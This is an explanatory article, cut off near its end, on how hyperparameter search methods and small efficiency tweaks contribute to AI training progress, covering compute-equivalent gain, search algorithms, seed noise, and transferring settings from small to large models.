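# Hyperparameter tuning and efficiency tweaks as sources of AI progress: how they work and how much they have added

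## What counts as a tweak, and how a gain in training efficiency is measured

Hyperparameter tuning is the search for better values of the settings engineers choose before training an AI model, such as how fast the model learns and how much text it processes at a time. Efficiency tweaks are small changes to a model's components or to the code that trains it. Both can reduce the computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Each change often saves only a few percent, but AI companies make many of them. People disagree about how much of AI's progress comes from these changes, partly because they define "tweak" differently and measure the gains in different units. Most of the public evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

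### What happens in a training run

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Experimental models have a few million of them, and commercial models have many billions. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step thousands of times. In each step, the program feeds the model some text and computes the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually came next. The program then works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves them all a little. Researchers usually judge a model by its validation loss, which is the loss on text it never trained on.

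Almost every part of that step has a setting. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Setting it too low wastes computation, while setting it too high can make the run fail. Batch size is the amount of text in each step. The schedule raises and lowers the learning rate over the run, typically with a short warm-up and a long decline. The optimizer is the rule that turns the computed directions into changes to the weights. Together with the details of the architecture and the weights' starting values, these choices make up the training recipe.

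Training compute, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts, and in about twice as many operations when the program computes the corrections. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, an MIT-led group, tested individual components on a model with 3.6 million parameters and 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training it on those 72 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²², nearly eight million times as much, which is close to the compute the group treats as typical of a notable model in 2023. Much of the difficulty in judging tweaks comes from this difference in size between the runs that researchers have the resources to repeat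 and the runs that matter commercially.

### Three kinds of small change

A tweak leaves the basic architecture, data and training objective unchanged. The simplest kind changes only a number. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed 77 successive records in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One record came from lowering a cap on the model's raw output scores from 30 to 15.

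Other tweaks replace a minor component of the recipe. Each layer of a model contains an activation function, a simple curve applied to the numbers passing through it. Gundlach and colleagues found that a newer activation function, SwiGLU, reached the same loss as the older GeLU with 1.17 times less compute. Changes to the optimizer, normalization (rescaling the numbers between layers) and the way the model encodes word order are also tweaks of this kind.

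Engineering changes make the chips carry out essentially the same learning procedure faster. FlashAttention, a well-known kernel, reorganises one time-consuming operation so that the chip spends less time moving data to and from memory. Sometimes the work is trivial. One record in METR's list came from upgrading PyTorch, the software library the training code runs on.

These tweaks are distinct from the larger sources of progress, which are new architectures, better data and more compute. A new architecture changes how the model processes text. For example, the Transformer, in which each token can draw directly on all earlier ones, displaced the LSTM, which reads in order and carries a running memory. Better data changes what the model learns from, and more compute allows a longer or larger run.

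Some important changes are hard to classify, including the correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, in the Chinchilla paper, that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Switching policies leaves the architecture unchanged and alters only the ratio of parameters to tokens. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), therefore treats the episode as the one serious mistake in hyperparameters that were otherwise about right. Yet the efficiency loss from that mistake grew with the size of the run, and Gundlach and colleagues rank the correction beside the Transformer as one of the two changes that dominate their accounts. It is reasonable to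 call the correction a hyperparameter change, but estimates that do so should state it, because including it can change the total considerably.

Mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of each layer into many sub-networks and send each token through only a few, are still Transformers, but they are better treated as an architectural change. The meaning of "architecture" varies, however. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), a separate analysis of the same speed contest, counts new activation functions and extra connections between layers as architecture, but they are minor components under the definition above.

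A tweak changes only a small part of the system, but it can still be hard to devise and important. The contest produced an optimizer, Muon, which METR grades as a breakthrough and which the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted. Muon counts as a tweak because it replaces one component and leaves the architecture and data unchanged. A tweak can also bring a substantial gain without being clever. METR describes a 30% speedup that came essentially from moving the code to a newly released attention library.

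### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare such different changes, researchers convert each one into the compute it saves. If an old training method reaches some loss with compute C, and a new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. Earlier work mostly used a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of C because it may depend on how large the training run is.

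Their comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM makes a good worked example, since the effect is large enough to see. They trained both at a range of small sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The 1.9 is the irreducible loss, the part of the error that no model could remove because text is not fully predictable. Now pick a target loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above that floor. Solving each equation for C gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for the Transformer and 8.5 × 10¹⁵ for the LSTM, a gain of roughly 7. At a harder target of 4.4 the two figures are 3.4 × 10¹⁶ and 8.4 × 10¹⁷, and the gain is roughly 25. (Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9 and 29 at these targets; rounding in the published coefficients is enough to explain the difference.)

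Dividing one curve by the other gives the whole function, f(C) ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the gain. Because the gain is scale-dependent, quoting it as one number is meaningless without stating the level of compute. If the old method stops improving before it reaches a target, no amount of compute will get it there, and the function is undefined at that target.

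When two curves have the same exponent, f(C) is a constant, and the gain is scale-invariant. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the new curve is the old one shifted left. Most small components seem to behave roughly like this, at least in small models. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts of their modern Transformer to older versions at once, and the fitted exponent changed only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089. They infer that none of the four changes the slope much by itself, although they did not test each one across the full range of sizes.

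Some gains, especially those from hyperparameters, may be scale-specific. For example, a particular learning-rate adjustment might help at one model size and do nothing at another. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* credits this idea to a colleague, Zachary Brown. Such a gain neither stays constant nor grows regularly with scale, and a measurement at a single size cannot distinguish it from one that persists as models grow.

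The fitted curve also shows that a small efficiency gain barely changes the loss. On the Transformer's curve, doubling the compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by only about 6%. A tweak worth 2% in compute lowers it by less than 0.2%, or about 0.006 when the loss is 5.3. Even a 1% reduction in the reducible part is therefore worth about 11% in compute.

### FLOPs, hours and dollars

Compute-equivalent gain is normally a ratio of FLOPs, so it misses a good part of what engineers do. FlashAttention shortens a run without reducing the FLOP count, so its gain is 1× in FLOPs, though Byrnes cites a threefold gain in hours for some set-ups. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives two general reasons why FLOPs are an imperfect measure of hardware needs. Chips sitting idle while they wait for data cost money but perform no operations, and chips perform operations faster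 on numbers in a shorter format, such as 8 bits instead of 16. Model FLOP utilization, the standard measure of how busy the chips are, captures the idle time.

A gain measured in dollars also reflects the price of hardware. OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 168 hours to train on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy beat its score on a set of 22 tests with a 3.04-hour run on eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of about $73 (figures reproduced in Willison, 2026). The newer run was 55 times faster and roughly 600 times cheaper, but neither number isolates the effect of a better training recipe, because the chips, data and code had all changed.

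*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* attempts to break down the fall in cost for an earlier replication by Karpathy, which cost $672 in 2024, down about 74× from an assumed $50,000. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly 10×. Another 3× is a true reduction in FLOPs, which Gundlach attributes to better data and less repetition of the same text. The remaining factor of about 2.25× comes from fuller use of the chips. By his estimate, then, very little of the fall came from tweaks to the learning procedure. But his inputs could be off by a factor of four, which is enough to eliminate the chip-use factor or make it quite large.

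The choice of unit can affect the measured gain more than anything else. METR compares two estimates of the efficiency gain on GPT-2 since 2019. Parker Whitfill's analysis gives 707×, measured in hours on fixed hardware, while Gundlach's gives about 75×, measured in cost. The two nearly agree on the yearly improvement in FLOPs.

Mixing units can also lead to double-counting. In an example from Byrnes, a company buys chips that handle a shorter number format, and its engineers adapt the training code to use it, which cuts costs by 1.3×. Byrnes points out that one person could count this saving as an algorithmic gain while another counts it as better hardware. Multiplying the two totals would then count the saving twice.

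### How small gains compound

Independent efficiency gains multiply, so many small ones can produce a large one. Thirty-five changes that each improve training efficiency by 2% would together double it, since 1.02³⁵ is almost exactly 2. But gains are not always independent, because two tweaks may fix the same weakness, and bundles of real changes have delivered less than the product of their individual gains.

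The best-known description of the sizes involved is in Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that every company at the frontier regularly finds "compute multipliers", often small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and once in a while very large ones of about 10×. In his example, a 2× multiplier cuts the cost of training a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks from $10 million to $5 million. He adds that companies spend the savings on training a better model. If the gains multiply together, about four small multipliers equal one medium one, and about thirteen equal one very large one. Amodei gives no list of multipliers and no measurements, and he counts both changes to the Transformer and ways of running it more efficiently on the hardware. His figures therefore give a rough sense of scale but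 don't show how much of the gain came from tweaks.

Forecasters care about the mix of scale-invariant and scale-dependent improvements because it affects what happens when compute stops growing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, multiplies a developer's actual compute by its efficiency gain to get "effective compute", so a forecast of future models needs a forecast of both. If most of the gain comes from many small, scale-invariant improvements, progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips for as long as people or AI systems keep finding more of them, and a legal cap on the size of training runs would limit AI capabilities less each year. If the gain comes mainly from a few changes that help more as runs grow, a freeze on compute would slow progress much more, and a cap would stay more effective. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*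 makes this argument but treats the past as a weak guide, because larger runs may reveal improvements that nobody could have detected at today's scale. The same uncertainty applies to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve their successors faster and faster without needing more hardware.

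## How hyperparameter search works, and why its returns shrink

Finding out whether a new hyperparameter value is better takes a training run, so every search method works in trials. A trial consists of choosing a value for each hyperparameter, training a model with those values, and recording its validation loss or error rate. The person running the search supplies the list of hyperparameters, a range for each, and a budget. The methods differ in how they pick the next trial and how long they let it run. Choosing sensible ranges still takes judgment. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, observe that search methods replace the problem of finding good settings with the problem of finding a good search space.

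### Grid search and random search

Grid search takes a few values of each hyperparameter and trains a model on every combination. The combinations are fixed in advance, so early results don't affect later runs. Its obvious weakness is that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. With four values each, four hyperparameters require 256 runs and seven require 16,384.

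Grid search also wastes runs by testing the same values repeatedly. If only one of two hyperparameters affects the result, a three-by-three grid uses nine runs to test just three values of that hyperparameter, while nine random points would test nine.

Random search draws each trial independently from the ranges, usually on a logarithmic scale for quantities such as the learning rate. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared it with earlier grid searches on small neural networks with seven hyperparameters. Across eight image-classification datasets, random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials. They fitted a statistical model of how the results depended on each hyperparameter and found that only one to four of the seven mattered on any given dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the others that did varied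 from one dataset to the next, so nobody could have designed a smaller grid in advance.

Random search needs many trials when good settings are rare. If they fill 1% of the search space, the chance that *T* trials include at least one is 1 − 0.99^T, so it takes 69 trials to reach a 50% chance and about 300 to reach 95%. Random search also doesn't use earlier results to choose later settings, so trial 100 is no more likely to find a good one than trial 1.

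### Using earlier trials to choose the next one

Model-based search, or Bayesian optimization, uses the results of earlier trials. After each trial, the program fits a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the loss at settings it has not tried. It then runs the setting with the highest expected improvement, E[max(y\* − y, 0)], where y is the predicted loss and y\* is a threshold such as the best loss so far. Predictions worse than the threshold count as zero.

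Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues tested two versions in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011). One uses a Gaussian process, a model that assumes similar settings give similar results and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Expected improvement is then high where the predicted loss is low, or where the uncertainty is large because the program has tried few settings nearby. The computation needed to update the model grows with the cube of the number of trials.

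The other version, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), models the settings that led to good and bad results. It splits past trials into the best 15% and the rest, and estimates how densely each group covers the search space. It then draws 100 candidates from the best group's distribution and runs the one with the highest ratio of that group's density to the other's. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of trials.

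Bergstra and colleagues gave each method 200 trials on a network with up to 32 hyperparameters. On the first of two hard datasets, random search reached 19.0% error, the Gaussian process 16.7% and TPE 14.1%. On the second, they reached 50.5%, 47.1% and 44.6%. Experts tuning by hand reached 18.6% on the first dataset in only 82 trials and 47.4% on the second in only 27. They roughly matched random search on the first dataset and the Gaussian process on the second, but TPE clearly beat them on both.

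These methods can perform arbitrarily badly if their statistical model is poor. Even a plausible model can lead them to a local optimum, a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Running many trials in parallel also makes them less effective, because the program must choose each new trial before the others have finished.

CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, maintains a probability distribution over the search space, described by a mean (the current best guess), a step size (how widely to search around it) and a covariance matrix (which settings to vary together). It draws a batch of settings from the distribution and trains a model with each. It then moves the mean towards the settings that performed better and stretches the distribution in the directions that helped. Learning the covariance matrix takes many training runs because it has 105 distinct entries with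 14 hyperparameters.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) mainly studied language models as searchers, but they also compared how well the classical methods tuned a language model of about 50 million parameters. Each method had 24 hours to tune 14 hyperparameters through five-minute trials, and they repeated every search three times. They measured performance in bits per byte, a form of validation loss.

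| Method | Average best result | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 0.991 | – |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| SMAC (a model-based method using decision trees) | 0.9778 | 36% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |

Random search achieved only about a quarter of TPE's improvement, partly because more than half its trials crashed. It might come closer to TPE in a search space where trials didn't crash. CMA-ES was the least consistent of the four. Its best search reached 0.9741 and its worst 0.9829, a spread far wider than the gap between its average and TPE's.

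### Stopping weak trials early

All the methods so far train every model to the end, even when it is clearly doing badly. Successive halving starts many trials with a little training each, discards the worst, gives the survivors more training, and repeats. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which 81 random settings get one unit of training each. The best 27 go on to 3 units, the best 9 to 9 units, the best 3 to 27, and the last one to 81. Each round uses at most 81 units, so the whole procedure uses no more training than running five settings in full.

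Early results may not predict final ones. If models improve slowly at first, or if the candidates perform similarly, the procedure can discard the setting that would have ended up best. Starting fewer trials and training each for longer reduces this risk, but the right balance is hard to know beforehand. Hyperband, the method Li and colleagues propose, therefore runs several versions of the procedure in turn, from the aggressive one above to one that trains five settings in full. The last version is random search, and including it limits the damage when early results are misleading.

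Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search on three image datasets, though a model-based method with its own early stopping did better on one of them. Hyperband picks its settings at random. *DEHB* (2021), which combines Hyperband with evolutionary search, notes that Hyperband can fall behind methods that learn from earlier trials when the search runs longer.

### Changing settings during training

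The best learning rate changes over a training run, so engineers often want a schedule rather than a fixed value. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) introduced population-based training, which searches for such a schedule. Many models train side by side with different hyperparameters. At intervals, the program replaces the weights and hyperparameters of any model that is doing badly with those of a better one. It then changes the copied hyperparameters slightly at random and continues training. The search takes about as long as one training run but uses the compute of the whole population.

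The method's weakness is that each comparison favors immediate improvement. Cutting the learning rate usually lowers the error at once, but good schedules keep the rate high for much of the run. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) used the method to tune the learning rate of an image classifier, and it reduced the rate almost from the start. The classifier reached 71.7% accuracy, against 76.6% with a schedule tuned by hand. Their revised method, which also considers how quickly a model goes on to improve, reached 76.5%, roughly matching the hand-tuned schedule but not beating it.

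### Why the returns shrink

The slowdown follows from the shape of the loss near its minimum. Suppose *d* hyperparameters affect the result, and the loss rises quadratically as any of them moves away from its best value. Let y\* be the best achievable loss and *g* the gap between a trial's loss and y\*. The following argument assumes random search without noise.

1. Because the loss is quadratic, a setting can be off by a distance proportional to √g in each direction and still have a gap below *g*. The settings that qualify fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to g^(d/2).
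2. A random trial lands inside that ellipsoid with probability c·g^(d/2), where *c* depends on the search ranges and on how steeply the loss rises.
3. All *n* trials miss it with probability (1 − c·g^(d/2))^n, which is close to exp(−n·c·g^(d/2)).
4. Adding up that probability over all values of *g* gives the expected gap of the best trial: Γ(1 + 2/d) · (cn)^(−2/d). The first factor (Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial) does not depend on *n*, so the gap falls as n^(−2/d).

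| Settings that matter (d) | Reduction in the gap from ten times the trials | Increase in trials needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 2 | 10-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 | 3.2-fold | 4-fold |
| 6 | 2.15-fold | 8-fold |
| 10 | 1.6-fold | 32-fold |

Returns shrink in both easy and hard cases, but for different reasons. Suppose a search is 2 percentage points of error above the optimum after 10 trials. With d = 2, the gap is 0.2 points after 100 trials and 0.02 after 1,000, so the last 900 trials gain little because the search was already close to the optimum. With d = 6, the gap is still 0.93 points after 100 trials and 0.43 after 1,000, so there is more left to gain, but gaining it takes many more trials.

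Which case is typical depends on *d*. Lourie, He and Cho (2025) offer a way to estimate *d* in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*. They derived the probability in the second step, extended it to include random noise, and ran 1,024 random trials on each of three tasks: pretraining a language model with 33 million parameters, adapting a text classifier, and training an image classifier. The predicted distribution closely matched the best 44%, 57% and 34% of the trials respectively, so the quadratic region was large enough to matter after the first trial or two.

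Lourie and colleagues estimated that the effective number of hyperparameters was only 2 for three image networks with seven adjustable settings, and 1 for two text classifiers with five. These estimates fit the range of one to four that Bergstra and Bengio had found earlier with a different method. If these figures are typical, tuning the familiar settings of a familiar model should achieve most of its possible gains within tens or hundreds of trials. Ferreira and colleagues likewise saw no meaningful improvement after about 300 trials, even with 14 settings.

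However, y\* is only the best loss within a given search space. A new optimizer or activation function can lower it, making room for further gains from search. The formula therefore implies a limit on the gains from tuning a fixed recipe, but not on those from repeatedly changing the recipe.

The n^(−2/d) rate also assumes random search, and a method that exploits the quadratic shape could do better. A quadratic surface in six dimensions has 28 coefficients, so without noise, a few dozen well-placed trials near the optimum would be enough to find the minimum. Without such assumptions, Li and colleagues note, Bayesian optimization also slows down exponentially as dimensions increase. For a large model, even a few dozen full-size trials are too expensive.

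### Seed noise and the luck of the winner

Two runs with identical hyperparameters give different results because a random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. To measure the effect, Lourie and colleagues retrained the image classifier 128 times with each of eight hyperparameter settings, ranging from good to bad. For the better settings, the error rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points, while the worst settings gave more erratic results.

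This noise limits which gains anyone can detect. If σ is the standard deviation across runs and an engineer trains each of two versions *k* times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k). A difference of two standard errors is a common threshold for taking a result seriously. For the image classifier, that threshold is 0.34 points with one run of each version, 0.12 points with eight and 0.06 points with 32. Halving the smallest detectable gain takes four times as many runs.

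In the earlier example, the remaining gap shrinks to the size of the noise after about 170 trials if d = 2, but only after about 46,000 if d = 6. After that, the ranking of the top trials is largely luck. Noise can also hide the gains from small tweaks to language models. On the Transformer curve fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, a tweak worth 2% in compute lowers a loss of 5.3 by about 0.006. If the seed noise were also 0.006, an engineer would need about eight runs of each version to detect the gain.

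Noise causes larger errors when a team picks the best result from a large search. If 100 settings are all equally good, the best result will still be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average by chance. With the image classifier's noise, that is an apparent gain of 0.3 percentage points when the true gain is zero. The exaggeration is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 trials and 3.2 for 1,000. In a real search, the winner is usually both good and lucky, and luck accounts for more of its lead when the candidates are close together, as they are late in a search. A team that accepts a series of small changes after one good run each will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

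The simplest remedy is to retrain the winning configuration with new seeds and report only those runs. Bergstra and Bengio accounted for a related source of luck, the limited size of the validation set, by averaging the test scores of all the trials, weighting each score by the probability that its trial was truly the best.

### How far one setting can serve many tasks

If a single setting worked everywhere, most of this searching would be unnecessary. Kasimbeg and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group, tested how close current methods come to this on eight tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods. The tasks cover image classification, speech recognition, translation, medical imaging, advertising clicks and the properties of molecules, and each has a target score and a time limit. Each method had to use one set of hyperparameters for all eight tasks.

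The main candidates were "learning-rate-free" optimizers, which calculate the learning rate during training. Several rely on a result for simple, bowl-shaped problems, where the best constant learning rate is D/(G√K). D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, G is a bound on the size of the gradients (the computed directions of change), and K is the number of steps. One of them, Prodigy, estimates D during training.

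With the default settings from their papers or public code, only one of these optimizers reached any target, and it did so on a single task. Kasimbeg and colleagues then searched for better defaults. They drew 200 random combinations of the remaining hyperparameters, such as momentum and weight decay (which keeps the weights small), and tried each combination on all the tasks. For the two most promising optimizers, Prodigy and Mechanic, they did this at three schedule lengths, then retrained the best three combinations for each length with five seeds. They put two standard optimizers, AdamW and NadamW, through the same procedure, but also searched for a fixed learning rate.

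The better defaults helped a great deal, but removing the learning rate did not. On a score that rewards reaching many targets quickly, AdamW got 0.498, NadamW 0.480, Prodigy 0.477 and Mechanic 0.469. AdamW and Mechanic reached four of the eight targets, and NadamW and Prodigy reached five. Of 36 finalists that had each ranked in the top three of their search, four reached no target when retrained. Luck in the search probably explains some of this, though the search and retraining used different scoring formulas.

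Another optimizer, Schedule-Free Adam, which needs no learning-rate schedule, did much better, reaching seven of the eight targets with one setting. Kasimbeg and colleagues took its results from an earlier competition on different hardware, so the comparison is approximate, but the lead is large. When they recalculated the scores together, Schedule-Free Adam scored 0.860 and AdamW scored 0.478. They suggest that eliminating the schedule may be as important as eliminating the learning rate.

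One good setting can therefore serve a surprisingly wide range of tasks, but these results probably overstate how well it works. The group chose the settings on the same eight tasks it used for scoring, so performance on a new task could be worse. The methods in the main comparison also used a schedule length based on each task's time limit, which is a form of tuning. Each task came in only one size, but the best learning rate for most optimizers changes as a model grows.

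## How settings are carried from small models to large ones

The largest networks are too expensive to train more than once, according to Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a post about research with OpenAI, so engineers can't search for their settings directly. Instead, they tune small models and use the results to predict good settings for the large one. Some rescale the large model's settings by fixed rules, so that the best values stay the same at every size. Others measure how the best values change across small models and extrapolate the trend.

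### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token inside its layers. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network either gave very bad results in the widest one or caused training to fail.

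The shift happens because random starting weights and the changes made by training add up differently. Each value in a layer is a weighted sum of the *n* values in the layer below. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as √*n*. Practitioners usually compensate by dividing the starting weights by √*n*. But training changes the weights in directions that line up with the inputs, so the effects of those changes reinforce each other and their sum grows as *n*. The same learning rate therefore changes the output of a wide layer more than that of a narrow one.

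Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a network so small that the algebra fits on one line. It has one input x, one output, and two lists of *n* weights, U and V, so that f(x) = (V·U)x. Under standard scaling, the weights in U start with a variance of 1 and those in V with a variance of 1/n. One training step at a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error. The output becomes:

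f(x) = (V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

U·U is a sum of *n* squares that average 1, so it is about *n*. Doubling the width doubles the jump in the output.

Cutting the learning rate everywhere would prevent the jump, but it would also almost stop some parts of the model from learning. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, change by an amount that doesn't depend on width. In a very wide model, a rate low enough for the other layers would barely change the embeddings.

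Maximal update parametrization, or μP, instead gives each type of weight its own scaling rule, so that every layer changes by a similar amount per step at any width. In the example, it reduces V's starting variance to 1/n², divides V's learning rate by *n* and multiplies U's by *n*. The two middle terms become θ U·U/n and θn V·V, and both stay close to θ however wide the network is. For Adam, the type of optimizer most language models use, the rules are:

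| Weights | Starting variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and biases | Same as standard | Same as standard |
| Hidden layers | Same as standard (1/width) | 1/width (standard: constant) |
| Output layer | 1/width² (standard: 1/width) | 1/width (standard: constant) |

An engineer who increases a model's width from 256 to 4,096 divides the learning rate of the hidden and output layers by 16 and leaves the rate for the embeddings unchanged. The engineer also makes a small change to how the attention mechanism scores matches between tokens.

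### The GPT-3 test

With μP, engineers can tune a narrow "proxy" model and copy its settings to the large one. The largest test by Yang and colleagues used the version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Their proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, making it 168 times smaller. A random search on the proxy used 7% as much compute as pretraining the target model. The large model trained with the resulting settings reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

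That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. The run with the original settings mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions. It also trained with 16-bit numbers, while the tuned model used 32-bit numbers because it kept failing with 16-bit ones.

A smaller experiment on translation was better controlled. The group gave direct tuning and μP the same amount of compute, enough for 5 trials of the full 40-million-parameter model or 64 trials of a model a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with μP, and copying the small model's settings without μP made training fail. Given the same number of trials, tuning the full-size model directly did slightly better. μP's advantage is that each trial takes less compute, and this advantage grows with the size of the target model.

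### Extending the rules to depth, batch size and training length

The theory behind μP covers width, but large models also have more layers and train on more text in bigger batches. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the best learning rate still changes with depth under μP. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total. Their method, CompleteP, divides that output by how many times deeper the model is than a small base model, and adjusts several optimizer settings to match. With CompleteP, the best learning rate stayed stable from 2 layers to 128.

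CompleteP used 11.8% fewer FLOPs than μP for models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings when each method had its best model shape, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.13×. For 179-layer models of the same size, which are unusually deep and narrow, it used 34.4% fewer, a gain of 1.52×. Both comparisons are with μP models whose settings came from a 2-layer network, so a team that retuned its deep models would gain less from CompleteP.

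Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, added rules for batch size, weight decay and training length. With Adam, the random part of each step is roughly proportional to the learning rate η, so over *k* steps it accumulates to about η√k. The rules keep η√k constant. If the batch becomes four times larger and the amount of text stays the same, the run has a quarter as many steps, so the learning rate doubles. The learning rate halves if the run has four times as many steps at the same batch size. Weight decay follows the same rule.

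The two groups disagree about how to adjust for depth. Dey and colleagues found that only dividing by the number of layers worked, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that dividing by the square root of that number also worked, and gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also point out that the published CompleteP code applied one Adam setting differently from what the paper advised. Dey and colleagues have since corrected the code, but it is still unsettled which depth rule to use.

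The Apple group also tested whether finer tuning helps. They gave 13 types of component their own learning rates, weight decay and other settings, some of which also varied with depth. With the best shared settings instead, a model with 50 million parameters needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. The group then transferred both sets of settings, without retuning, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 420 times the compute. The gain fell to 1.32×, a drop of two-thirds on a logarithmic scale. If it kept shrinking at that pace, another 420-fold increase in compute would leave about 1.1×, though two points are weak evidence for a trend. The group doesn't know whether the rules transfer these settings imperfectly or whether large models benefit less from them.

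### Fitting power laws to the best settings

The alternative to rescaling is to find the best settings at several small sizes, fit a curve and read off the value for the large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek LLM in 2024, using compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that now covers later models too, gives the formulas, where C is training compute:

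- Batch size in tokens = 0.2920 × C^0.3271
- Learning rate = 0.3118 × C^−0.1250

Ten times the compute therefore calls for a batch about twice as large and a learning rate 25% lower.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, fitted a more detailed formula, the Step Law, at the Chinese company StepFun. It treats the number of parameters outside the embeddings (N) and the number of training tokens (D) separately:

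- Learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307
- Batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

The Step Law project trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Its main test was a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a combination the group had held out when fitting its formula. The group trained 120 versions with different learning rates and batch sizes, then compared the lowest loss with the loss at the settings each formula predicted. The Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the lowest, compared with 0.37% for a formula from Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, and 0.93% for DeepSeek's formula.

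An error of 0.93% at this size wastes about a fifth of the compute, and one of 0.09% wastes about 2%, according to the loss formula from the Chinchilla paper (given below). The test gave the Step Law an advantage, because Li and colleagues had fitted it to the same training recipe. DeepSeek's formula also uses only total compute, so it gives the same settings for a small model with a long run and a large model with a short one if both use the same compute.

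Checking a formula this thoroughly takes a lot of compute. The 120 test runs alone used about 7 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly six times the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Porian and colleagues fitted their formula with only 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and later concluded that less than a tenth of that would have been enough.

The fitted formulas and the rescaling rules can also contradict each other. For ten times the data, the Step Law multiplies the batch size by 3.7 and doubles the learning rate. For the same increases in data and batch size, the Apple group's rules lower the learning rate by about 40%. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues kept weight decay and Adam's other settings fixed when fitting the Step Law, while the Apple group rescales them. An engineer who uses a formula from one recipe in another could therefore change the learning rate in the wrong direction.

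### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues, corrected the most wasteful known error in extrapolating from small models, which was in the ratio of parameters to training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. For 100 times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 29 times larger with only 3.5 times the data. The Chinchilla rule increases both tenfold.

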